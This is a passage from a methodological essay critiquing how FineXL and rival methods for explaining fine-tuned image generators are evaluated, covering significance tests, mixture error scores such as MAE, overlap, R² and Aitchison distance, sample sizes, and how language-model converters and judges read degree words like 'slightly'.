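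Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially as all the methods presumably explained the same models. The right comparison counts the models that only one of two methods got right. Wang and Gao's totals don't include this count, but they limit it. Over all three datasets, VisDiff made nine errors and FineXL four. In the best case for FineXL, its four errors are among VisDiff's nine, and FineXL alone was right on the other five models. If the two methods were equally good, a five-to-nothing split in either direction would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. In the worst case, the methods never failed on the same model and the split is nine to four. A split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 27%. Even in the best case, then, FineXL's lead over VisDiff just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance.

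FineXL's lead over the naive method is much more secure. The naive method made 18 errors and FineXL made four, and even the least favourable split has a probability of about 0.4%. Since FineXL also relies on GPT-4o for its concepts, this suggests that GPT-4o is better at naming differences than at estimating their size, and that the CLIP arithmetic helps. The lead over GSCLIP falls in between, with a probability of 1% to 8%.

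These calculations treat the models as independent, but they aren't entirely. Mixtures of the same two styles share training pictures, so one difficult pair can cause several errors. With only two or three pairs per dataset, the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

Wang and Gao claim that FineXL reduced the error by at least 50% compared with the baselines. Against VisDiff, the number of errors fell from four to one (75%) on the synthetic set, from two to one (50%) on the Style Transfer set, and from three to two (33%) on WikiArt. The claim is therefore wrong for WikiArt, although the numbers are so small that a different result for a single model could change whether it holds.

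They also expect FineXL's advantage to grow with more aspects and more levels. They tested more levels only for one style at a time and didn't test three or more aspects. Concepts can overlap in more ways when a mixture has more styles, so the advantage could just as well shrink.

### From 33 concepts to two amounts

A mixture of two styles has two amounts to estimate, and base data makes up the rest. FineXL produces a coefficient for each of dozens of concepts. Wang and Gao write that they represent the levels of the aspects as coordinates and measure how often a method selects the true coordinate, but they don't explain how they convert the concept coefficients into coordinates.

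There are several ways to do it, and they can give different answers. Suppose one of the two styles is cartoon, and FineXL returns 0.30 for "cartoonish", 0.15 for "bold outlines" and 0.10 for "bright colours". Adding up all the coefficients that seem to belong to the style gives 0.55, which is closest to a half. Taking only the highest coefficient gives 0.30, which is closest to a quarter. If the second style is colourful too, someone also has to decide which style "bright colours" belongs to.

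Wang and Gao's own illustration has this problem. For a pair of synthetic styles, they plot coefficients for three concepts, "cartoonish", "bright colors" and "black-white", in models trained on the first style, the second style and both. The coefficients change from model to model, as they should, but coefficients for three concepts can't be read directly as the shares of two styles. One coefficient is −0.28, which makes sense as a description because fine-tuning can make pictures less bright or less cartoonish, but a style can't make up a negative share of the training data.

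One solution would be to record the full list of coefficients for each model trained on a single style, then find the blend of the two lists that best matches the mixed model's list. This would avoid having to assign concepts to styles by hand and would also solve the problem of scale. But Wang and Gao's test would then measure how well FineXL works for someone who already has a model of each pure style. A person browsing adapters on a sharing site has no such models and usually doesn't know which two styles to look for.

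Wang and Gao also don't indicate how much the results vary with retraining on the same mixture. The Wilson intervals don't fully cover this variation, because they don't show whether a different training run would have changed the answer for a particular model.

### Ranking the strength of a single style

In the single-aspect test, the models differ only in how long they trained on one style, and Wang and Gao treat longer training as a higher level. Each method assigns a number to every model. Wang and Gao rank the models by this number and compare the ranks with the true order. If the model at level 3 ranks fifth, its error is 2. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of these errors.

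Interpreting the errors requires knowing how well an uninformed guess would do. Putting the models in random order gives an expected error of (L² − 1)/(3L) for L levels, which is 3.3 for ten levels. Giving every model the middle rank, which is 5.5 for ten levels, lowers the average error to 2.5. The table shows both guesses below Wang and Gao's results.

| Method | Synthetic, 3 levels | Synthetic, 5 levels | Synthetic, 8 levels | Synthetic, 10 levels | Style Transfer, 10 levels | WikiArt, 10 levels |
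|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineXL | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| VisDiff | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| GSCLIP | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Naive method | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Chg2Cap | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Diff Caption | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| *Random order* | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| *Same middle rank* | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

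With ten levels, Diff Caption and Chg2Cap did about as well as a random order. On the two collections that Wang and Gao didn't generate, even VisDiff and GSCLIP had errors close to those from giving every model the same rank. FineXL was clearly better than that baseline on all three sets. With an error of 1.4 to 1.6 ranks out of ten, it could tell light training from heavy training but would often confuse neighbouring levels.

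On the Style Transfer set, VisDiff identified 88.9% of the mixtures, but its ranking of strengths was no better than the uninformed guess. This is probably because a phrase can show which style is present without showing how strong it is. In the multi-aspect test, each style has only three levels, so knowing which styles are present already eliminates most of the wrong answers.

VisDiff and FineXL both had an error of 0.2 with three levels, and FineXL did better only as the number of levels grew. Wang and Gao note that every method's error rises with more levels, but more levels also allow ranks to differ by more. Dividing by the largest possible error for one model, L − 1, corrects for this. FineXL's error is then 10% of the range with three levels and about 8% with ten, while VisDiff's rises from 10% to about 18%. So FineXL doesn't lose accuracy relative to the range on a finer scale, which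 is the best evidence in the paper that its numbers contain information that the verbal explanations lack.

The claim of a 56% improvement, which also appears in the abstract, comes from this test. On the synthetic set, FineXL's error was 0.7, which is 56% lower than the 1.6 of the best baseline, VisDiff. Wang and Gao also apply the 56% figure to the real-world datasets, but the reduction was 36% on WikiArt (from 2.2 to 1.4) and 24% on the Style Transfer set (from 2.1 to 1.6), where the naive method was the best baseline.

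Results for the other generators were similar. On ControlGAN, which doesn't generate images by gradually removing noise, FineXL's errors were 0.9, 1.4 and 1.4 for the three datasets, between 26% and 40% below the best baseline. On Anole-7B, which generates an image piece by piece, as a language model generates text, its errors were 1.5, 0.7 and 1.8, between 21% and 30% below the best baseline. FineXL had the lowest error in all nine combinations of generator and dataset, which is more convincing than the size of any one improvement.

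The number of styles each average covers is unknown. The test must have used more than one style or had some tied ranks, because the rank errors in a single ranking without ties always add up to an even number. With ten models, such a ranking could have an average error of 0.6 or 0.8 but not 0.7. Nobody can calculate a confidence interval for these errors without knowing the number of styles or how much the errors varied between them.

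The test also lacks a comparison with an obvious alternative, which is to rank the models by the length of V. Wang and Gao define the level of personalisation as the divergence between the personalised model's outputs and the base model's, and the length of V measures a divergence of this kind directly, without concepts, GPT-4o or decomposition. If this ranking did as well as FineXL's, the low errors would show that CLIP can measure how far a model has moved from the base model, but they wouldn't support the scores for individual concepts. It is also unclear which of FineXL's many coefficients Wang and Gao used for their ranking.

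### How sensitive the scores are to FineXL's settings

Wang and Gao varied two of FineXL's settings on the synthetic set. One was the wording of the question to GPT-4o. A shorter version raised the error from 0.4 to 0.5 with five levels and left it at 0.7 with ten. A longer version changed neither error.

The other was the size of residual at which FineXL stops adding concepts:

| Permitted residual, as a fraction of V | Concepts needed | Ranking error, 10 levels |
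|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 33 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1.1 |

The residual did not fall below about 0.09, however many concepts FineXL added. Wang and Gao chose a threshold of 0.2 using the same data as the main test, which can make results look better than they are. This probably made little difference, because the error was the same for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3.

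A residual of 0.2 means that the 33 concepts account for 96% of the squared length of V. CLIP's vectors have at least 512 entries, and 33 random directions in 512 dimensions would account for only about 6% on average. The number of concepts therefore doesn't explain the close fit, and the concepts that GPT-4o proposes describe the change that CLIP registers.

For a human reader, though, 33 scores are a long explanation of a model that learned one style. Wang and Gao omit concepts with small scores from their illustrations but give no rule for choosing them. A user might well prefer the version with nine concepts, whose error of 0.9 is still below VisDiff's 1.6. With a shorter list, someone trying to recover a mixture would also have fewer concepts to assign to aspects.

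### Are the coefficients amounts?

Both tests convert FineXL's coefficients before scoring them, one into ranks and the other into a choice from a short list. Neither shows directly whether a coefficient of 0.4 corresponds to twice as much of a style as 0.2, though two smaller experiments give some idea.

In the first, Wang and Gao edited faces with a technique that adjusts a generator's internal representation, and used the strength of the edit as the true level. For moustaches, the coefficients were:

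| Editing strength | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineXL's coefficient | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The coefficients are in the correct order, and FineXL's ranking error for facial features was 0.3, against 0.8 for GSCLIP and 0.9 for VisDiff. But the moustache coefficient rises by 0.79 between strengths 1 and 5 and by only 0.07 between 5 and 9. Wang and Gao explain that the generator's internal space differs from CLIP's, so the relationship needn't be linear. It's also possible that the moustache was already complete at strength 5. Either way, treating the coefficients as proportional to the editing strength would give badly wrong estimates for the upper half of the scale.

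The second experiment compared versions of Stable Diffusion, with version 1.1 as the base model. FineXL gave "vibrant and contrasting colors" a coefficient of 0.18 for version 1.4 and 0.34 for version 2.1. Dunlap and colleagues had already used VisDiff to find a difference in the same direction between the first and second generations of the model. When they checked it by measuring colour saturation in the pictures, the average was 112.61 for the second generation and 110.45 for the first on one set of prompts, and 97.96 and 93.49 on another, so the newer pictures were about 2% and 5% more saturated. Saturation is only part of what makes colours vibrant, and the two experiments used different baselines. Even so, the coefficient can nearly double when the pictures change by a few per cent.

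## Which numerical score suits a mixture?

Wang and Gao used two scores, exact matches and ranks, but neither measures how far an estimated amount is from the true one. Other scores do, but the choice among them can change which of two answers comes out better.

The model trained on half vivid and half abstract pictures has the mixture (0.5, 0.5, 0) for vivid, abstract and base data. One explanation leads to the answer (0.5, 0, 0.5), which has the right amount of vivid data but misses the abstract data. Another leads to (0, 0, 1), as if the model had learned nothing new. Someone who never looks at the model answers a third of each. The first answer seems the most informative, but the third answer does best on the usual scores.

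In the formulas below, pₖ is the true share of component k and qₖ is the estimated share. K is the number of components including base data, so K = 3 here. (In the earlier count of possible mixtures, K left base data out.)

### Exact matches, average errors and overlap

*Exact-mixture accuracy*, the share of test models whose mixture is exactly right, ignores how wrong a wrong answer is, so all three answers above score zero. It also needs a list of possible mixtures and a rule for answers that aren't on the list. For example, "60% vivid, 40% abstract" is not one of the six mixtures in halves, so it counts as correct only if the tester rounds it to the nearest one. Rounding doesn't work for an answer of equal shares, which is equally close to three of the six.

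The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average difference between the estimated and true shares:

MAE = (1/K) Σ |qₖ − pₖ|.

For (0.5, 0, 0.5) the differences are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives an MAE of 0.33.

*Overlap accuracy* starts from the same differences:

overlap = 1 − ½ Σ |qₖ − pₖ|.

The sum is halved because it counts every misplaced share twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. Overlap also equals the sum of the smaller of pₖ and qₖ over all components, so an overlap of 0.5 means that the answer assigns half of the training data to the correct components.

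| Answer (vivid, abstract, base) | MAE | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Equal shares | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Neither score depends on where the errors are. The answer (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) has both aspects in the right ratio, and its only error is that the personalisation is too weak. It gets the same score as (0.5, 0, 0.5), which omits one aspect.

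### Every score needs an uninformed guess beside it

Equal shares score better than (0.5, 0, 0.5) because they are never very wrong about any component. Readers can't tell much from an MAE of 0.33 or an overlap of 0.5 until they know what someone could score without looking at the model.

The best uninformed guess depends on the score and on the test. Over all six mixtures in halves, guessing equal shares gives an average overlap of 0.5 and never an exact match. Always guessing "half vivid, half abstract" gives the same average overlap and is exactly right one time in six. A random mixture is a weaker baseline. Huang and colleagues, who recovered mixtures of text categories from small language models, reported results for both random mixtures and equal shares. On news topics with GPT-2, their comparison method, which adds up membership tests on single examples, had an MAE of 0.200. This was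 better than a random mixture (0.239) but worse than equal shares (0.179), so the method failed on that dataset.

Even a baseline of equal shares can be too easy to beat when outsiders know roughly what to expect. Luo and colleagues used ground-truth figures in which web text made up 95.5% of the training data of OLMo-2, an open language model. Their method, LLMSurgeon, estimates such mixtures from generated text and reached an overlap of 89.2%. Guessing "all web" without access to the model would have reached 95.5%. For an image adapter, a similar guess might come from its name or trigger word.

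A second remedy is to report presence and amount separately. The answer (0.5, 0, 0.5) includes one of the two aspects, adds no false ones, and gives the correct amount for the one it includes. Equal shares include both aspects but are off by 17 points on each amount, and (0, 0, 1) includes neither aspect.

The score for presence also has to measure both soundness and completeness. Over the six mixtures, guessing equal shares identifies every aspect present, but only six of its twelve identifications are correct. The error in amounts should be calculated only over the aspects found, and always reported with the number found. Without that number, a method could look precise by reporting only the aspect it estimates with most confidence. The threshold for which aspects matter also has to apply to the estimated shares, since these are rarely exactly zero.

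### Why a small MAE can mean little

The sum of the differences equals K × MAE, and by the definition of overlap it also equals 2(1 − overlap). Therefore

MAE = 2(1 − overlap)/K.

An estimate that shares no components with the true mixture has an overlap of zero and an MAE of 2/K. This MAE is 0.67 with three components, 0.20 with ten and only 0.023 with 87. A small MAE may reflect a large number of components more than an accurate estimate.

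The results of Huang and colleagues, who used datasets with three to ten categories, show the effect. The MAE of equal shares fell from 0.220 with three categories to 0.069 with ten, although the overlap stayed between 0.63 and 0.67. The version of their method with the lowest average error on the model BERT had an MAE of 0.087 with three categories and 0.040 with ten, but its overlap fell from 0.87 to 0.80, so it did worse on the harder task. They also average MAE over datasets with different numbers of categories, which gives the datasets with few categories more influence.

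A more extreme case is StarCoder, a language model trained on 87 programming languages, for which Luo and colleagues reported an overlap of 30.37%, an MAE of 0.018 and an R² of 0.01. Assigning every language an equal share would give a slightly better MAE, about 0.017, and an overlap of about 26%. Luo and colleagues nevertheless took the low MAE as confirmation that LLMSurgeon still filters out irrelevant languages.

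The reported figures also don't agree with each other. An overlap of 30.37% implies an MAE of

2 × (1 − 0.3037)/87 = 0.016,

while an MAE of 0.018 implies an overlap of about 22%. Rounding can't explain the gap. The errors that Luo and colleagues list for the individual languages add up to about 140 percentage points, or 1.6 points per language, which supports 0.016. Some of these errors are large. LLMSurgeon estimated 0% for both Java and JavaScript, whose true shares were 13.0% and 9.7%, and 27.0% for Python, whose true share was 9.1%. It is hard to call that successful filtering.

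R², the *coefficient of determination*, avoids the problem with K by comparing squared errors:

R² = 1 − Σ (pₖ − qₖ)² / Σ (pₖ − 1/K)².

Shares that sum to one have an average of 1/K, so the denominator of R² is the squared error of guessing equal shares. R² therefore compares an answer with an uninformed guess. It is 1 for a perfect answer, 0 for equal shares and negative for anything worse than equal shares. In the running example, (0.5, 0, 0.5) has an R² of −2 and (0, 0, 1) has −8. Because R² squares the errors, a few large ones can determine the result, while errors in rare components have little effect. R² is undefined when the true mixture is equal shares.

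Some researchers use R² to mean the squared correlation between estimated and true values, which can be badly misleading here. The answer (0, 0, 1) has a squared correlation of 1, the best possible, because its shares lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against the true ones, even though that line slopes downward.

Luo and colleagues don't give their formula for R². Their figures for the individual languages give roughly −0.5 under the first definition and 0.15 under the second, neither of which is close to the reported 0.01. Perhaps the reported MAE and R² came from a different run than the overlap. Either way, the StarCoder estimate was slightly better than equal shares by overlap and clearly worse by squared error, mainly because of Python and Java. When results are this close to the equal-shares baseline, the choice of score can determine whether a method seems to work at all.

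Overlap is the best single score of these for comparing tests with different numbers of components (K). Its scale doesn't shrink as K grows, and readers can understand it without a formula.

### Absolute and relative errors

Statisticians and computer scientists have studied a very similar problem under the name *quantification*, which means estimating what fraction of a set belongs to each class, such as the share of tweets that support a candidate. A quantifier can get these fractions right while misclassifying individual items, so accuracy on single items can't replace a score on the mixture. Suppose a classifier sorts 100 vivid and 100 abstract pictures and mislabels 20 of each. It is wrong about a fifth of the pictures, but its estimate that 50% are vivid is correct. A classifier that mislabels only ten pictures, all of them vivid, makes fewer mistakes but gives a worse estimate of 45%.

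Sebastiani (2018), in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, set out eight properties that an error measure might have and checked nine measures against them. All nine give zero error only to a perfect estimate and a larger error when a mistake on one class grows at the expense of another. None has all the properties Sebastiani considers desirable, even if a measure needs only one of the two that exclude each other.

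A measure has *absoluteness* if a given error counts the same whatever the true share, and *relativity* if it counts more when the true share is small. Sebastiani's example for absoluteness is an airline that estimates how many passengers won't turn up. Underestimating the share by five percentage points leaves the same number of seats empty whether the true share is 10% or 20%. His example for relativity is estimating how many deaths have a particular cause. Overestimating the share by one percentage point could suggest an epidemic if the true share is 0.01%, but not if it is 10%.

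MAE satisfies absoluteness, and relative error satisfies relativity. Sebastiani's closing recommendation swaps the two, but his definitions and table of properties are clear. Absolute error usually suits someone choosing a style, because ten points too much vividness matters about equally at any level. Someone screening models for a small amount of harmful training data would care more about relative error.

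MAE lacks one property on Sebastiani's list, a fixed maximum. Its maximum is 2(1 − the smallest true share)/K. With three components, this is 0.67 if one has a true share of zero and 0.44 if all three shares are equal. Dividing by the maximum would fix the range but violate absoluteness. Sebastiani prefers to accept the varying range, since it affects every method in the same way. That is reasonable when the methods explain the same models, but not when readers compare averages from two tests with different mixtures.

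*Relative error* divides each difference by the true share:

relative error = (1/K) Σ |qₖ − pₖ| / pₖ.

A true share of zero causes a problem. The usual solution, which Sebastiani also adopts, is to add a small number ε to every true and estimated share, then rescale each set of shares to sum to one. A common choice is ε = 1/(2n), where n is the number of items, which gives 0.0025 for 200 training pictures.

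Researchers who study *compositional data*, meaning lists of parts that make up a whole, often use a distance named after the statistician John Aitchison. It compares the ratios between components instead of the shares themselves. For each mixture, one takes the logarithm of every share and subtracts the average of these logarithms. The Aitchison distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two resulting lists. Since zero has no logarithm, it too requires a substitute for zero shares. With the same substitute as before, the running example gives:

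| Answer | Relative error, n = 200 | Relative error, n = 2,000 | Aitchison distance, n = 200 | Aitchison distance, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 45 | 445 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 67 | 667 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 134 | 1,334 | 9.2 | 13.0 |

Using ten times as many pictures in the same proportions makes the relative errors ten times as large, even though the true mixture and the answers stay the same. Almost all of the relative error comes from base data, whose true share is zero.

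The Aitchison distance grows more slowly, but it can also rank answers oddly. With 200 pictures, the answer (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) has a distance of 1.3 from the truth because it reports 1% base data where there was none. The answer (0.6, 0.4, 0) has a distance of only 0.3, although its MAE is ten times as large. All six mixtures in halves have at least one zero share, so neither score suits them. The Aitchison distance would suit mixtures that contain some of every component better, especially if the ratio of vivid to abstract matters more than the amount of base data.

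Kullback–Leibler divergence, the most common measure after absolute error in Sebastiani's survey, has a related weakness. Its formula, Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), becomes infinite when an answer leaves out a component that is present. Without smoothing, (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1) would both score infinity, while equal shares would score 0.41.

### When ranks are fairer

All the scores for amounts assume that the estimates are shares. FineXL's coefficients aren't, and neither are the scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o assigned to verbal explanations in the single-aspect test. Wang and Gao used ranks there so that they could compare methods whose numbers are on different scales. For L models with different true levels, the rank error is

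rank error = (1/L) Σ |estimated rank − true rank|.

Ranks are also the only fair choice when we know just the order of the true values. This is the case for training length, since nobody knows whether 200 steps affect a model twice as strongly as 100.

The disadvantage of ranks is that they discard the distances between values. Suppose three models have vivid shares of 0, 0.5 and 1. A method that reports 0, 0.9 and 1 has a rank error of zero, although its estimate for the second model is off by 40 percentage points. A method that reports 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 also has a rank error of zero. If it instead reports 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03, the last two models swap places and the rank error rises to 0.67, even though the reported shares have barely changed.

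Ranks also need several models, so a user with a single adapter and a coefficient of 0.4 has nothing to rank it against. Ranks work badly for the six mixtures in halves too, because many of them tie. The vivid share is 0 in three of the six, 0.5 in two and 1 in one, and a tester would have to decide how to rank the ties before comparing any methods.

When the true shares are known, calibration keeps more of the information. The tester uses some of the models to find the curve that best converts each method's numbers into shares, then scores the converted numbers on other models. Huang and colleagues used a similar split for the trained version of their method, with 32 mixtures for fitting and eight for testing in each of five rounds. Calibration makes it possible to compare amounts across methods with different scales. But the scores show how well the methods perform with the help of known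 examples, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

### How many test models are needed?

Suppose one method truly identifies 90% of mixtures and another 80%, which is close to the observed gap between FineXL and VisDiff. Both explain the same models. Let b be the share of models that only the better method gets right, and c the share that only the other gets right. The usual formula for such paired results gives the number of models as

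n = (1.96 √(b + c) + 0.84 √(b + c − (b − c)²))² / (b − c)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If the two methods fail independently, then b = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and c = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The sum is 0.26 and the difference 0.10, so

n = (1.96 × 0.51 + 0.84 × 0.50)² / 0.01 ≈ 202.

In the most favourable case, the better method fails only on models where the other also fails. Then b = 0.10 and c = 0, and 77 models are enough. If the methods never fail on the same model, the test needs just over 230. Wang and Gao probably had 54 models across all three datasets, which is too few even for the most favourable case.

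The formula also assumes that the models are independent, but mixtures of the same two styles are not. If a test has six mixtures per pair of styles and the results within a pair have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of models rises by a factor of 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, from 202 to 303, or about 51 pairs. Using more pairs with fewer mixtures of each would be more efficient. The existing picture collections offer plenty of pairs, since fifteen styles make 105, although pairs that share a style would still not be fully independent.

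A score that measures distance can reduce the cost, because it also uses the difference between a near miss and a complete failure. For the average difference in overlap between two methods, the number of models is approximately

n = (2.8 s/d)²,

where d is the difference the tester wants to detect and s is the standard deviation of the difference from model to model. To detect a difference of 0.05 in overlap, a test needs 32 models if s is 0.10 and 71 if s is 0.15. With 40 mixtures per dataset, as in the test by Huang and colleagues, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be about 0.44 s, or 0.044 if s is 0.10. These values of s are only illustrations, and a tester would need a pilot run on perhaps ten models to estimate the real one.

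## How can an explanation in words be scored against proportions?

The scores for amounts compare estimated shares with true ones, but many explanations contain no shares. Suppose a method describes the model trained on half vivid and half abstract pictures as "vivid, slightly abstract". The phrase has both aspects right but suggests the wrong balance. It would fit a mixture of 80% vivid and 20% abstract pictures, but also one of 50% vivid pictures, 10% abstract pictures and 40% base data.

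Testers can score the phrase in four ways. They can convert it into numbers, ask a judge whether it matches the true description, check whether it leads a reader to the right option on a list, or give a reader a task that requires a good explanation. This one phrase can be rated perfect, half right or wrong, depending on the method.

### Turning words into numbers

Wang and Gao converted explanations in words into numbers, using the language model GPT-4o as the *converter*. For mixtures, it inferred an approximate level for each style. FineXL and the naive method produce numbers directly, so only the other four methods needed a converter.

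The resulting score measures the explainer and the converter together. Suppose a fraction a of a method's texts are good enough to identify the mixture. Let c be the probability that the converter finds the right mixture from a good text, and g the probability that it does so by luck from a bad one. The expected accuracy is then

accuracy = ac + (1 − a)g.

If 90% of the texts are good, c is 0.7 and g is 0.3, the accuracy is 66%. If only 60% are good but a better converter raises c to 0.9, the accuracy is again 66%. Using the same converter for every method doesn't solve the problem. Accuracy equals g + a(c − g), so with c = 0.7 and g = 0.3, a 20-point difference in the share of good texts becomes an 8-point difference in accuracy. With this converter, a method with flawless texts could not score above 70%, while a method that gives its own numbers has no such limit.

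How well a converter works depends partly on how it treats words of degree. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested this by giving Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and asking it to set the new share of time as a number. The architects had three tasks whose shares summed to 100%, so each answer had the same form as a mixture of three components. Tabach tried ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", 30 times each.

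"Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" always led to a share of 0.50. "Moderately" led to a lower median of 0.45, and the stronger words led to medians between 0.60 and 0.70. The ten words produced only five different medians. Tabach suggests that 0.50 was a hedge, and that the model may have interpreted "moderately" as a request for restraint. Making the model's answers more random spread them out but didn't restore the differences between the words.

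This could cause large errors in a ranking test. Suppose an explainer used the ten words perfectly, one for each of ten levels of training, and a converter assigned Claude Haiku's values. "Moderately" would drop from fifth-lowest to lowest, the four weakest words would tie, and so would the two strongest. If tied models share their average rank, the errors total at least 10, a mean of at least 1.0 per model. On the synthetic set, FineXL's error was 0.7 and VisDiff's was 1.6, so the conversion alone would have made a perfect verbal explanation score worse than FineXL.

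The same habit could help in a test with mixtures in halves. The table shows three defensible ways to convert "vivid, slightly abstract" into shares of vivid, abstract and base data, in that order. The true mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 0).

| Reading of "slightly" | Converted shares | Overlap with the truth | Nearest of the six mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth, with no base data | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.70 | Vivid only (wrong) |
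| A tenth, with base data | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.60 | Half vivid, half base data (wrong) |
| A half, as in Tabach's test | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.00 | Half vivid, half abstract (right) |

Guessing equal shares gives an overlap of 0.67. Depending on how "slightly" is read, the same phrase can score a little better than this uninformed guess, worse than it, or perfectly, and the perfect score comes from the least natural reading.

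The number for a word can also depend on its context. Tabach repeated the test while telling the model the current share. When that share was 0% or 5%, the medians for weaker and stronger words were about 40 percentage points apart. At 50% the gap was 5 points, and at 75% the median was 80% for all ten words. At 89%, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs, typically because the shares had to sum to 100%. The proportions in a mixture must also sum to 100%, so a converter's number for "slightly abstract" may depend more on how much it has already assigned to "vivid" than on the word "slightly".

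Tabach tested only one model, which had to carry out an instruction rather than interpret a description. Tabach also chose the order of the ten words. GPT-4o may have treated Wang and Gao's texts differently. But Wang and Gao's warning about arbitrary values applies only to texts without words of degree, and Tabach's results suggest that adding such words would not always help.

### How people understand the same words

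People disagree about the amounts that words like "slightly" express, but they mostly agree on the order. Tabach cites a 1990 study by Mosteller and Youtz on expressions of probability, in which individual interpretations varied widely but the averages kept their order. Tabach also cites a 1959 survey by Cliff, in which adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" behaved like stable multipliers of an adjective's strength. But a multiplier for "slightly" can't be converted into a share until someone assigns a value to "abstract" on its own.

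Quantity words such as "some" and "most" come closer to stating a share. In *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (2023), 25 online workers assigned percentages to such words. Their answers for "few", "some" and "most" covered wider ranges than those for "no" and "all". "Some" was closer to "few" than to "most", and "few" and "most" hardly overlapped. These words can therefore be used to rank shares, but probably not to estimate them to within ten percentage points.

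Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed images of black squares and white circles to 240 people, 40 for each of six languages, and to five models, including GPT-4o. Each respondent described the squares as "a few", "some", "many" or "most" and estimated their share of the shapes. People's use of "most" peaked when they put the share at 91–100%. For two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, the typical share was between 51% and 70%.

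People and models had the same options, so the lack of an "all" option doesn't explain the gap, although it may have pushed people towards "most" for nearly full pictures. The gap could easily change the result of a mixture test. If an explanation is "mostly vivid, with some abstraction", a reader who takes "mostly" to mean 95% would end up closest to the mixture with only vivid pictures, and one who takes it to mean 60% would end up closest to half vivid and half abstract.

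Wang and Gao could defend conversion by pointing out that users need amounts too. Someone who wants to know how abstract an adapter is must also get an amount from the text, so a text with no word of degree deserves a low score. I find this convincing for texts such as "a modern artistic style". It is less convincing for a text that calls one model "slightly" abstract and another "moderately" abstract, if people would understand the difference and the converter doesn't. The defence also doesn't cover users who don't need amounts because they only want to avoid abstract pictures.

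### Asking a judge whether the words match

A *judge* is a person or language model that rates how well an explanation matches the true description, so the explainer doesn't have to give numbers. Dunlap and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each of VisDiff's descriptions as 0 (no match), 0.5 (partial match) or 1 (perfect match).

To check the judge, Dunlap and colleagues compared its grades for 200 descriptions with the average grades of four people and found a correlation of 0.80. This is fairly high, but correlation is unaffected by consistent leniency. It would be perfect even if the judge's grades were always 0.2 higher than people's.

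Truetsch and colleagues instead report how well their judge agreed with hand grading, which is more informative. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI, and its instructions included scoring rules for borderline cases. The researchers graded over 1,000 descriptions by hand using the same rules. The judge gave the same grade as they did for 80.3% of the descriptions, and its mean absolute error was 0.104.

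Together, these two figures show how serious the disagreements were. Two grades can differ only by 0.5 or by 1. Let x be the share of descriptions with a difference of 0.5, and y the share with a difference of 1. Then

x + y = 0.197 and 0.5x + y = 0.104,

so y is about 0.01 and x about 0.19. The judge confused a perfect match with a complete miss in only about 1% of cases. Nearly all the disagreements involved partial matches, which is a problem for mixtures, because an explanation with the right aspects in the wrong amounts is a partial match.

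The grade for "vivid, slightly abstract" also depends on how the tester words the truth. The phrase could well earn a 1 if the true description is "vivid and abstract", but 0.5 is more likely if it is "half vivid, half abstract". The single word "vivid" would probably get 0.5 as well, although it leaves out half the training data. A tester could avoid this by asking the judge separately whether the explanation includes each aspect, whether it adds a false one, and whether it puts them in the right order.

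### When similar words describe different things

Judges can also miss large differences in quality when they only compare wording. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used several methods to describe the categories in collections of texts, such as news topics, and scored each description in two ways. First, GPT-4 graded how similar in meaning the description was to the category's true name, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. Then a language model applied the description to every text, and Zhong and colleagues compared the texts it selected with the true category using the F1 score, which is high only if most of the selected texts belong to the category and most of the category's texts are selected.

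On the news collection AG News, prompting a language model for descriptions scored 0.43 for F1 and 0.60 for wording, as graded by the judge. Zhong and colleagues' method doubled F1 to 0.86 but raised the wording grade only to 0.62.

Their results for encyclopedia entries from DBpedia show why:

| True category | Description | Wording grade | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete | "sports" | 0.5 | 0.98 |
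| Artist | "music" | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Plant | "a specific species of plant or animal" | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Animal | "a specific species of plant or animal" | 0.5 | 0.65 |

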